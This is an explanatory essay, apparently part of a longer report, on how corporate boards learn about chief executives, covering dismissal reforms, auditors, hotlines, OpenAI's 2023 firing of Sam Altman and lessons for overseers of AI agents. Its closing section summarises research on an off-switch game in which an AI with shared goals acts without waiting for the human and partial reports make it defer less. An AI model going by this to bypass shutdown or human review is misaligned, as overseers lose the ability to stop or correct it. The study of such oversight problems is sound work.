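At first, only a shareholders' meeting could remove a chief executive in these countries. Thirteen of them later let boards do it without a shareholder vote, each at a different time. Companies fired about 3.2% of chief executives a year in the five years before the reform. The rate rose to 13.3% in the year the law took effect and then averaged about 9%.

A poor opinion of the chief executive raised the probability of dismissal by 22.5 percentage points before the reforms and by about 49 points afterwards, while the effect of poor results stayed the same. Cornelli and colleagues suggest that a director can show shareholders a missed budget but will struggle to convince them that someone they have never worked with is incompetent, whereas fellow directors have seen the chief executive at work. As this explanation predicts, this kind of soft information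 gained importance only where the fund held a minority stake, since a majority owner could already dismiss the chief executive at will.

It is harder to tell whether the dismissals helped, because boards tend to dismiss chief executives at companies that are already in trouble. In a simple comparison, companies that fired their chief executive were 3.8 percentage points less likely to be sold or floated soon afterwards. Cornelli and colleagues used the legal reforms to get around this problem. In a made-up example, a reform raises the share of companies that fire their chief executive by 10 percentage points and the share that are later sold by 5 points. If the reform affected sales only through dismissals, each extra dismissal raised the chance of a sale by 50 points.

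By this method, dismissing the chief executive nearly doubled the probability of a sale or flotation. It also improved the next year's results by 1.6 points on the five-point scale, enough to move a company from missing its budget to beating it.

The method also magnifies errors. In the invented example, if the reform raised sales by one point in some other way, the estimate would be 10 points too high. For example, chief executives might have worked harder once the board could fire them, or the same governments might have improved business law in general. Several findings count against these explanations. The reforms increased sales only where the fund held a minority stake, and sales did not increase when newspapers first reported that a reform was coming. Five other countries passed a weaker reform, which let shareholders choose whether to give the board this power. None of the shareholders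 in the sample did so, and neither dismissals nor sales changed.

The evidence that the dismissals helped is fairly convincing, but how much they helped is less clear. When Cornelli and colleagues allowed for fixed differences between companies, the estimated improvement in results rose to 2.3 points but became much less certain.

### Why listed companies are different

The directors in the study had unusually good reasons to pay attention. A typical fund owned about a quarter of the company, and its manager needed to sell investments successfully to earn a profit and raise the next fund. An independent director of a large listed company usually has much less money at stake. Cornelli and colleagues think their findings are most relevant to other companies with a large shareholder, whether listed or private.

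Their chief executives also stood to gain from a successful sale, which may be why directors complained of shirking, self-dealing or similar behaviour at only 27 companies. The study is therefore good evidence about incompetence, but provides little evidence about chief executives who hide wrongdoing. It also doesn't show exactly how directors formed their opinions. Many probably came from working with the chief executive, who may find it harder to fake competence in person for several years than in a set of slides.

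In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) made the same comparison as Guo and Masulis, between listed companies that had to add outside directors and those that already had enough. Adding outsiders improved a company's performance when they could easily learn about the business and worsened it when learning was difficult.

They judged how hard it was for outsiders to learn about a company by how many stock analysts followed it, how wrong their earnings forecasts were and how much they disagreed. In a 2007 draft of the study, a typical increase in the share of outside directors (one standard deviation) went with a return on assets 1.6 percentage points higher at companies that were easy for outsiders to understand, and 2.2 points lower at companies that were hard to understand. The average effect across all companies was about zero, which may explain why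 earlier researchers had trouble finding one.

The measures reflect what investors can learn, and a director may know more than an analyst. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that outsiders will find things out once they are appointed.

*The Complementarity Between Signal Informativeness and Monitoring* describes a model in which more informative results can make it more valuable to investigate the chief executive, so better figures do not necessarily reduce the need for soft information. In the earlier worked example, the incumbent was worth 82 before any warning and a replacement 72. A vague warning might lower the incumbent's value to 80, and further questions would rarely change the board's decision. A more reliable warning might lower it to 73, and almost any further fact could then decide whether the incumbent stays.

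### What US rules require

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, and the two main US stock exchanges tightened their own rules the following year. Some of these rules create independent channels for information to reach the board, or protect such channels from management.

| Source of information | Main US rule for listed companies |
|---|---|
| Other executives on the board | No requirement to have any. Most directors must be independent. |
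| Internal auditors | The New York Stock Exchange requires an internal audit function, and the audit committee must meet its staff separately. |
| External auditor | Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an audit committee made up only of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees the auditor. |
| Meetings without management | Both exchanges require them regularly. |
| Employee hotline | Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the audit committee must set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously. |
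| Site visits | No general requirement. |
| Share prices | No requirement that directors use them. |

These rules specify what a company must have, but a company can follow all of them without its directors learning much. Regulators wrote most of them in response to scandals, before anyone had good evidence about which channels worked.

### Executives who want the top job

A company's other senior managers know far more about the chief executive's work than outside directors do. *Determinants of Board Size and Composition* (Raheja, 2005) models a board that includes some of them. These insiders know whether the chief executive's projects are good, but they may be worse off if they reveal a bad one. The outside directors can reward honesty because they help choose the next chief executive.

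Suppose a manager has a 60% chance of persuading the outsiders that a project is bad. If the manager fails, the chief executive takes revenge, and the manager loses 30. The expected loss from speaking up is 0.4 × 30 = 12, so the manager needs to value success at 20 or more to speak up (0.6 × 20 = 12). A manager who expects to be next in line might value it that much, but one who is about to retire, or whom the outsiders would never promote, probably would not.

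A board with more outsiders can more easily reject a bad project, but the outsiders find it harder to coordinate and have fewer insiders to inform them. Vanderbilt University's *Three years into Sarbanes-Oxley, Vanderbilt professor cautions it may worsen board performance* (2005) reported Raheja's concern that increasingly strict rules on board membership could upset this balance. On most S&P 500 boards, the chief executive is now the only insider. Other executives may still present to the directors, but the chief executive can more easily decide when they do.

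A rival for the job also has a reason to make the chief executive look worse. Directors can correct for this if they know who wants the job and check that person's claims with someone who doesn't. A manager who took part in the problem is harder to deal with. At WorldCom, the finance chief knew more about the false accounts than anyone, and the prospect of promotion is unlikely to have led him to reveal them.

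*A Theory of Board Control and Size* (2005) models a board whose insiders and outsiders each know things the others don't and disagree about which projects are worth doing. If outsiders control the board, insiders may not give them full or accurate information. Adding a finance chief to the board therefore gives the other directors a potential source, but they still have to give that person a reason to be honest.

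### Meetings without management

Directors who meet without the chief executive can find out what the others have noticed, although the meeting brings in no new facts about the company. This addresses the problem in Warther's model, because directors can combine warnings that each would otherwise have kept to themselves.

The exchange rules make these meetings routine because asking for one would be an accusation if directors met alone only when something was wrong. WorldCom's outside directors first met alone on the day they decided to seek Bernard Ebbers's resignation.

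The chief executive can weaken these meetings without attending. Directors may have ten minutes at the end of a long day, with only management's papers to discuss. A friendly chair may also tell the chief executive who said what. The case for the rule requiring these meetings rests mainly on theory and on failures like these, because the effect on what directors say is hard to measure. Directors don't need strong evidence to try the rule properly, since doing so takes little effort.

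### Auditors and the fraud they miss

Internal auditors are employees who test whether the company's controls and records are reliable. They can look inside systems that directors never see, but they are easy to discourage if they report to the managers they are checking, as WorldCom's did. An audit committee can reduce this risk by deciding the head auditor's pay, budget and dismissal itself. The committee must also make sure the auditors ask broad enough questions, which Wells Fargo's auditors did not do.

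External auditors don't work for the chief executive, but before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act management often had a large say in choosing and paying them. The act moved these decisions to the audit committee. Auditors still depend on management for most of the documents, and an auditor who wants to keep a client may avoid conflict with management.

Auditors reveal only a small share of reported frauds at large US companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied such frauds from 1996 to 2004. In a draft of the paper, employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 6%. People whose job was to look for fraud found 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and just over half afterwards. The act may well have helped, but the criminal case against Arthur Andersen probably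 also made other auditors more careful.

These shares cover only frauds that became public. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the audit firm Andersen to estimate how many stay hidden. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for existing problems because they might be blamed for missing them. Suppose this extra scrutiny revealed fraud at 9% of Andersen's former clients, and ordinary scrutiny revealed it at 3% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of it.

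Dyck and colleagues estimate that a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. On these figures, about 7% of the companies with no known fraud are hiding one, so a director should take only limited comfort from a clean record.

The estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. It would be too low if the new auditors also missed some frauds, which they surely did. Many hidden cases may be small, since the largest 20% of detected misstatements that inflated income account for 92% of the money involved, according to *Fraud Power Laws*.

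Too much monitoring by directors can also hurt a company. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) studied boards where most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. Companies with these boards manipulated their earnings less, and their dismissals of chief executives followed performance more closely. But they also made worse acquisitions and had lower market values, particularly if their business was complex. Directors who spend most of their time monitoring may have too little left to give advice, or managers may consult them less.

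### Employee hotlines

Employees revealed more of these frauds than any other group. Business Ethics (2010) quotes Dyck, Morse and Zingales's conclusion that employees seem to lose from reporting fraud. The main exception is fraud against the government, where US law can give the person who reports it a share of the money recovered. An anonymous hotline offers no reward, but it can make reporting less dangerous.

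In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. In a 2018 CLS Blue Sky Blog post about an earlier draft, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, they reported that a typical increase in hotline use (one standard deviation) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements.

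Companies with busy hotlines did not have more lawsuits, which suggests that more reports don't simply mean more misconduct. Stubben and Welch think that reports let managers fix problems early. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies encourage employees to use the hotline but avoid lawsuits for other reasons. In the draft, companies with weaker governance or more signs of earnings manipulation used their hotlines less, so directors may receive the fewest reports where they need them most.

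According to Security Magazine, the data came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems. The results may still be right, but other researchers can't easily check them.

For a board, the bigger problem is that hotlines mostly inform management. In Stubben and Welch's data, managers reviewed the reports and decided the outcome. Managers can safely handle a complaint about warehouse theft, but one about the chief executive or the finance chief has to go straight to the audit committee. The law requires the committee to set up a procedure for accounting complaints, but the directors still have to make sure that no executive can filter these complaints or reclassify them as personnel matters.

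Directors can also misread the number of hotline reports. If it falls from 200 to 100, misconduct may have halved, or employees may have stopped trusting the hotline. An anonymous staff survey, run by someone who reports to the board, would help directors tell which happened.

### Site visits and share prices

A director who visits a factory can talk to people who never present to the board. At Wells Fargo, a few private conversations with branch staff might have revealed more about sales targets than long risk reports. Directors who live near the company may also hear from its employees, suppliers and customers without arranging a visit. EBRD staff used site visits as one of their sources, but the study of their reports could not separate the value of the visits from that of the other sources.

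Management can easily control a visit by choosing the site, the date and the people directors meet. A visit at short notice is harder to prepare for, and directors will probably hear more if they can talk to staff without the boss present. Directors who live nearby also risk becoming friends with the chief executive.

Investors collect information from more places than a board can, and some of it ends up in the share price. A price can fall because customers are leaving, even if the board papers don't mention it. *Does Algorithmic Trading Affect Forced CEO Turnover?* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2024) tested whether directors learn from prices in this way. Computer programs now do much of the trading in shares, which makes it harder for investors to profit from their own research. Investors therefore have less reason to do that research, and the price contains less information that directors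 don't already have.

The study covered 11,828 company-years from 2012 to 2019. The link between poor share returns and dismissal was about 56% weaker in the tenth of companies with the most algorithmic trading than in the tenth with the least. The effect was stronger where directors' trades in their own company's shares suggested they were poorly informed. As algorithmic trading increased, boards also relied more on accounting profits and held more special meetings. This suggests that directors had been learning from the share price and looked for other sources of information when it became less useful.

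Companies with a lot of algorithmic trading may differ in other ways that affect dismissals, so Kim and colleagues also used earlier share prices to predict algorithmic trading. US shares trade in one-cent steps, which are 0.1% of the price of a $10 share but 0.01% of a $100 share, and trading algorithms work better when the steps are smaller relative to the price. But companies with low share prices may also have more problems, so this method only partly rules out other explanations.

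A chief executive can't set the share price, but can influence what investors believe. If the published accounts are false, the price reflects them until somebody finds out. Directors who look at accounting profits instead are relying on figures that management prepares. The share price is therefore most useful when it conflicts with what management says, because the directors then have something specific to ask about.

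### Do boards act before outsiders notice?

Studies of public fraud leave out cases that directors stopped early. Hazarika, Karpoff and Nahata (2012), in *Internal Corporate Governance, CEO Turnover, and Earnings Management*, looked for signs of such early action. They compared earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or worse than they were, with later chief executive departures. Companies that managed their earnings more were more likely to force out their chief executives, and did so sooner. This held whether the company was doing well or badly, and even when no regulator or corrected accounts had exposed the problem first.

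This suggests that some boards dismiss manipulators before the public knows about them. But the researchers estimated earnings management from published accounts. The directors may have had a private source, or they may have become suspicious after reading the same accounts. Some boards may have dismissed a manipulator for an unrelated reason, as WorldCom's did with Ebbers.

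## What happened when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman?

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two of his most senior colleagues had given the directors evidence about his conduct, so this board had the kind of independent source of information that Wells Fargo's directors needed. On 21 November, the directors agreed to take him back. Three of the four who had removed him then left the board.

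### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a business that could raise money from investors, but the non-profit's board kept control. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the non-profit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

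The board had six members. Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three held no equity in OpenAI, and investors could not vote to replace them.

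The board also removed Altman and Brockman as directors, which the board of an ordinary Delaware company cannot do. This took the votes of all four other members. If one had changed sides, the vote would have been tied, which may help explain why they moved quickly and in secret.

### Where the directors got their information

Much of the public record comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, sued in 2024, claiming that the company had abandoned its charitable purpose. Witnesses testified about the dismissal in depositions and at a trial in spring 2026.

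CNA reported that Sutskever told the court he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had spent about a year gathering evidence. He had discussed it "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner testified that the board's decision began partly with Sutskever confiding his concerns, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

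The independent directors then asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his testimony of 1 October 2025, he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever believed the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He said Altman would have found a way to make the discussions go away if he had learned about them. A second memo criticized Brockman.

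Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever admitted under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer that he had not checked several of her claims. One was the memo's unflattering account of how Altman had left an earlier job. Murati had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it.

In the memo, Sutskever also accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go through an internal safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He said he had since realized he did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. He still thought second-hand knowledge could be useful, but called it "an invitation for further investigation". In the memo, he had suggested other people the directors might talk to.

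Murati's testimony fills part of this gap. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*. This appears to be the same incident. Murati can speak first-hand about what Altman told her, but whether it was false depends on what the lawyers had decided.

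A long memo from one main source can look like stronger evidence than it is. In the earlier worked example, one warning raises the chance that the chief executive is bad from 30% to 52%. Three warnings with independent errors would raise it to 87%, but three that all depend on the same person's judgement might leave it close to 52%. Murati's screenshots were records made at the time, so the directors had more than her word, but they still depended on her choice of what to show them.

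The directors also knew some things directly. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was public, and each director knew whether anyone had mentioned it to them beforehand. In Adams and Ferreira's model, by contrast, a chief executive can safely keep quiet because directors don't know what they are missing.

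Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her account needs support from other sources. Toner's testimony provides some. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and candor and his resistance to the board's oversight, rather than a single cause.

### Five days in November

Altman was in Las Vegas for a motor race when Sutskever told him on a video call that the board had fired him. This detail comes from 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article that draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI.

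The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, which had made it harder for them to do their job. It gave no examples. The board named Murati interim chief executive and said that Brockman would no longer be chair but would keep his job. Brockman quit in protest. The board had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors, according to Fortune (2023).

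Murati soon began trying to bring Altman back. On 19 November, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, who held the post until 21 November, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Meanwhile, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman there. Murati was the first to sign. The employee numbers come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg.

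The remaining directors also met with Anthropic, a rival AI company, to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" by the idea.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembers Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would have been right, but he did not think these qualified. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left it.

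### Why the dismissal did not hold

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their vote. But a dismissal lasts only if enough people will keep working for the company under someone else. An AI company depends on a fairly small number of researchers and engineers whom its competitors would gladly hire. Microsoft's offer meant that they could leave together and keep working with Altman. Murati testified, according to Financial Express, that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and Musk's companies were also trying to recruit them.

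The risk of a walkout changes how much evidence a board needs to dismiss a chief executive. In the worked example, the company is worth 100 under a good chief executive, 40 under a bad one and 72 under a replacement. Suppose the staff might also leave after a dismissal, which would reduce the company's value to 10.

| Chance of a walkout | Average value after a dismissal | How sure the board must be that the chief executive is bad |
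|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.0 | 47% |
| 20% | 59.6 | 67% |
| 40% | 47.2 | 88% |
| 60% | 34.8 | Even certainty is not enough |

A board that is 52% sure its chief executive is failing should dismiss him if the staff will accept the decision, but not if there is a one-in-five chance that they will leave. Three independent warnings would raise its confidence to 87%, enough to justify that risk. Once a walkout is slightly more likely than not, even proof of his failings would not justify dismissal. Estimates of what a dismissal costs, such as Taylor's, come mostly from companies where the staff stayed and the dismissal was final.

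The example assumes that directors care about the company's value, as shareholders would want, but OpenAI's directors had a duty to a mission. If they believed that OpenAI would harm humanity under Altman, they might have accepted its collapse, which seems to be what Toner meant. Most of the people whose cooperation they needed disagreed.

A board can make a walkout less likely by explaining its decision, but OpenAI's directors said very little about theirs. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, although she had supplied much of their evidence. The directors may have had good reasons for their silence, since publishing examples might have exposed her as a source or started an argument over claims that nobody had checked. But employees then had to weigh an accusation without details against their own knowledge of Altman.

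Secrecy had a similar drawback. It probably protected the board's sources and stopped Altman from organizing resistance before the vote, but it also kept the directors from finding out whether Microsoft, the other executives or the staff would support them. If an independent channel of information works only while it stays secret, directors can make only limited use of it when they later have to justify a decision in public.

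The directors had not secured the support of even their own informants. Murati testified that Altman was sometimes deceptive and had undermined her, but that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. She said her complaints were "very much around management", and she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". In Raheja's model, a senior manager reveals bad news about the chief executive in the hope of getting the job. Murati got the job, at least temporarily, but used it to argue for Altman's return. Toner later remarked that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win without realizing that she was the one deciding the outcome.

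Sutskever's change of mind is more striking because he had wanted Altman dismissed. He testified that he signed the letter to try to save the company from destruction. Neither he nor Murati seems to have signed out of new trust in Altman. The 700 signatures are therefore poor evidence that the staff thought the board's accusation was false. An employee who expected everyone else to leave had good reason to sign whether or not Altman had been candid with his directors.

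### What WilmerHale found

After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board formed a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee a review. According to OpenAI (2023), they chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and went through more than 30,000 documents. OODA Loop (2024) notes that OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report itself.

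According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, and that the 17 November announcement accurately described the directors' reasons. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted hastily, without notifying important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

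Both sides can cite these findings as support. A board with broad discretion may dismiss a chief executive even when the executive's conduct doesn't require it, so the summary doesn't show that the directors were wrong to lose confidence in Altman. It confirms that they gave their real reasons for firing him, but it doesn't settle whether he had misled them.

WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This is consistent with the complaints about ChatGPT and the internal safety board, because a director can object to not being told about a product without thinking that the product is dangerous.

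The new board said it had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board as a director. Bret Taylor, now its chair, told reporters that the previous board had acted in good faith. Two of the people who oversaw the review got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. That is some reason to be cautious about a summary without the underlying report, but not to assume that WilmerHale's lawyers got the facts wrong.

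OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. If complaints about the chief executive go straight to the directors, an executive in Murati's position won't need to pass screenshots to them through a colleague.

### Sworn evidence and an unanswered question

At the trial, Altman disputed witnesses' portrayal of him as dishonest, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt by Musk to undercut a competitor.

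Lying under oath was risky, but the witnesses still were not neutral. Sutskever and Murati had both founded rival AI companies, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats. Altman was a defendant, and Musk wanted the court to remove him from his job. The most convincing testimony is perhaps the testimony that reflected badly on the witness, such as Sutskever's admission that he had not checked what Murati told him. He also criticized a decision he had helped make, saying that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced".

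On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's advisory verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors did not rule on the merits of Musk's claims (Fortune, 2026). Those claims were about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so even a ruling on the merits might not have decided whether Altman had been candid with his directors.

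The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes a separate appeal to that court, which Musk's company xAI brought in a trade secrets case.

### Which explanations remain open

Almost everyone who has spoken about the process thinks the board handled it badly. Murati said the way the directors acted "caused complete and utter chaos", and WilmerHale and Sutskever criticized their haste. The same directors might have succeeded with the same evidence if they had heard Altman's reply, prepared Microsoft and published a proper explanation. But warning Altman and Microsoft would have given him time to rally his supporters, which might have prevented the vote.

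Weak evidence is another possible cause. If the directors had interviewed Lightcap and Kwon, they might have had a case strong enough to show the staff. But Murati knew much of the evidence firsthand and still wanted Altman to stay. She feared for the company's survival, so more proof of the same conduct probably would not have changed her mind, though it might have changed the minds of employees who knew nothing about the accusations.

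Employees' financial interests could also explain the letter. Staff with equity in OpenAI stood to lose money if the company broke up, whereas the independent directors had no such stake. Sutskever's holding was worth about $7 billion by May 2026. He testified that he had not been concerned about losing it the weekend after the dismissal, and his lawyer told him not to say what he thought it was worth at the time. His denial, even if accurate, is weak evidence about the motives of 700 other people.

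These explanations are hard to separate because an employee might have signed the letter to protect her shares, out of loyalty to Altman, or because she thought the board had treated him unfairly. In a confidential survey that weekend, staff could have said whether they would stay if the board produced its evidence, or if a new employer matched the value of their shares. Without such evidence, the case gives no reliable estimate of how much each cause mattered. It does show that a board can receive damaging information from inside the company and still be unable to replace the chief executive.

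### What the board can do now

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director of the company, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the Foundation's safety committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

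The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares rather than its 26% stake, so it could sell its other shares and still choose the board, Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Bracy, who belongs to a coalition that campaigns for stricter oversight of OpenAI, complains that the company's articles give the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions" without defining them.

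Many of the Foundation directors who hold these powers also sit on the company board they are supposed to check. Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026 and who attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. In July, OpenAI added the heads of two banks to its boards ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

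Normally, an internal group assesses the risks of a new model, and Altman or someone designated in his place then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The safety committee can overrule that decision, but only if it learns about a problem in time and is willing to act. The new legal rights are clearer than those of 2023, but they don't stop employees from leaving, so a future board that wanted to dismiss Altman would still have to persuade enough of them to stay.

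## What can overseers who rely on AI-written reports learn from boards?

Directors have begun to read reports written by AI systems, and so have the people who supervise those systems. A director who asks an AI tool to summarize the board papers is still judging the chief executive. But an engineer who can stop or retrain an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) often has to judge the agent by its own account of what it did, so the engineer's position is much closer to that of a board whose chief executive writes the board papers.

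### A director with an AI assistant

Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, expect AI to narrow the gap between what managers and directors know. An AI tool can search a long set of papers before a meeting, compare the company with its competitors and suggest questions. Many directors could use this help. According to the magazine *Director*, Stanislav Shekshnia of Insead and Valery Yakubovich of Wharton led a comparison of human boards with boards made up of AI systems. The human directors showed "limited engagement with the pre-read", while the AI boards cited figures from the documents and "reconciled discrepancies in real time".

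A tool like that might have helped Wells Fargo's directors in May 2016 by adding up the two yearly totals of dismissed employees and pointing out that the sum was about ten times the figure from the year before. But it could not have helped in May 2015, because management had deleted the total from the presentation. A tool that reads only management's papers can find contradictions in them, but it isn't an independent channel of information.

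Larcker and colleagues expect managers to use AI too, rehearsing their presentations with it and asking it privately for the weakest points in their arguments. This will improve an honest manager's proposal, but it may also help a dishonest manager remove inconsistencies from the board papers, so directors shouldn't be much reassured when their own AI tool finds nothing wrong.

A tool with access to the company's own records would be much more useful. Larcker and colleagues think it could give directors practically the same information as management, as long as management didn't choose which records to include. But they note that current AI models make errors and don't always admit when they don't know something. They also expect that a monitoring tool would raise many red flags, and that directors who didn't examine them all would leave a written record of warnings they ignored. The paper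 has no data on boards that have tried this.

### A chief executive with an AI adviser

Chief executives may gain more from AI than their directors do. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) cites a large international survey in which top executives' use of AI grew by more than 50% in 2025, and chief executives used it more than their colleagues did.

Their own model extends the idea of the friendly board. A chief executive who can't solve a problem may ask the directors for help, but the request suggests a lack of ability and may lead to dismissal. AI offers private advice that carries no such risk. Asking the board is worthwhile only if

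probability of dismissal × value of the job ≤ (board's success rate − AI's success rate) × bonus

In one of the paper's charts, with the values scaled up, the job is worth 48 and the board has a 60% chance of solving the problem. Without AI, the best bonus is 40, and the chief executive will ask for help if the risk of dismissal is at most 50%. If an AI adviser can solve 20% of these problems, the best bonus falls to 33.3, partly because the job is now safer, and the chief executive will ask only if the risk is at most 28%. The board therefore has to become friendlier to hear about the problem.

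Directors can use AI too, but in this example their success rate would have to rise from 60% to 92% before they could be as strict as they were at the start. Ferreira and Li conclude that AI will make boards stricter only if it improves directors' advice much more than it helps chief executives. They leave testing this with data to others.

### An off switch and an AI that knows more

In most models of boards, the chief executive hides information because of a conflict of interest. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI system may avoid shutdown even when it fully shares the human's goals.

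They start from a 2017 model called the off-switch game, in which the human knows everything the AI knows, and also knows what the human wants. The AI then loses nothing by waiting for the human's decision, because a rational human will stop it only for a good reason. In the new version, each side sees something the other doesn't:

1. The human and the AI each observe part of the situation.
2. The AI acts at once, waits for the human or turns itself off.
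3. If the AI waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off.
4. Both receive the same payoff.

In the main example, the human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code for the job is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays nothing:

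| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0 the code yields −1 on average, so the human switches the AI off. On version 2.0 it yields +2, so the human lets it run. Overall, the human and the AI get an average of 1.

The human and the AI do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human still stops modern code on version 1.0, but no longer blocks legacy code that would have worked there. The average rises to 1.75, which is the best the two can do without talking to each other. The AI bypasses the human because the human would sometimes stop it for lack of information, not because the AI has a hidden aim.

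A truthful report would solve the problem, because a human who knew which kind of code the AI had could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a rational human if it can pass on everything it has observed.

However, a report that passes on only part of what the AI observed can make it defer less than it would with no report. An invented example with three versions and three kinds of code shows how:

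| | Code X | Code Y | Code Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +6 | −3 | +2 |
| Version 2 | −3 | +6 | +2 |
| Version 3 | −3 | −3 | −1 |

With no messages, the AI does best by always waiting, and the average payoff is 1.11. If it can send one of two messages, it does best to tell the human whether the code is X or Y, since the right decision then depends on the version. That leaves no message for Z. Using the same message for Z as for X or Y would make the human block Z too often, so the AI runs Z without asking. The average payoff rises to 1.67, compared with 1.56 if the AI still always waited. With a third message, the AI can report every kind of code, so it always waits again and the average rises to 1.78.

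Each extra message raises the payoff, but the first one weakens the human's control. Garber and colleagues prove that a single extra message can turn an AI that always waits into one that almost never does. Giving the human more information can have a similar effect. In one example, the human learns the full version number instead of only its first digit, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33 but leads the AI to wait less often.

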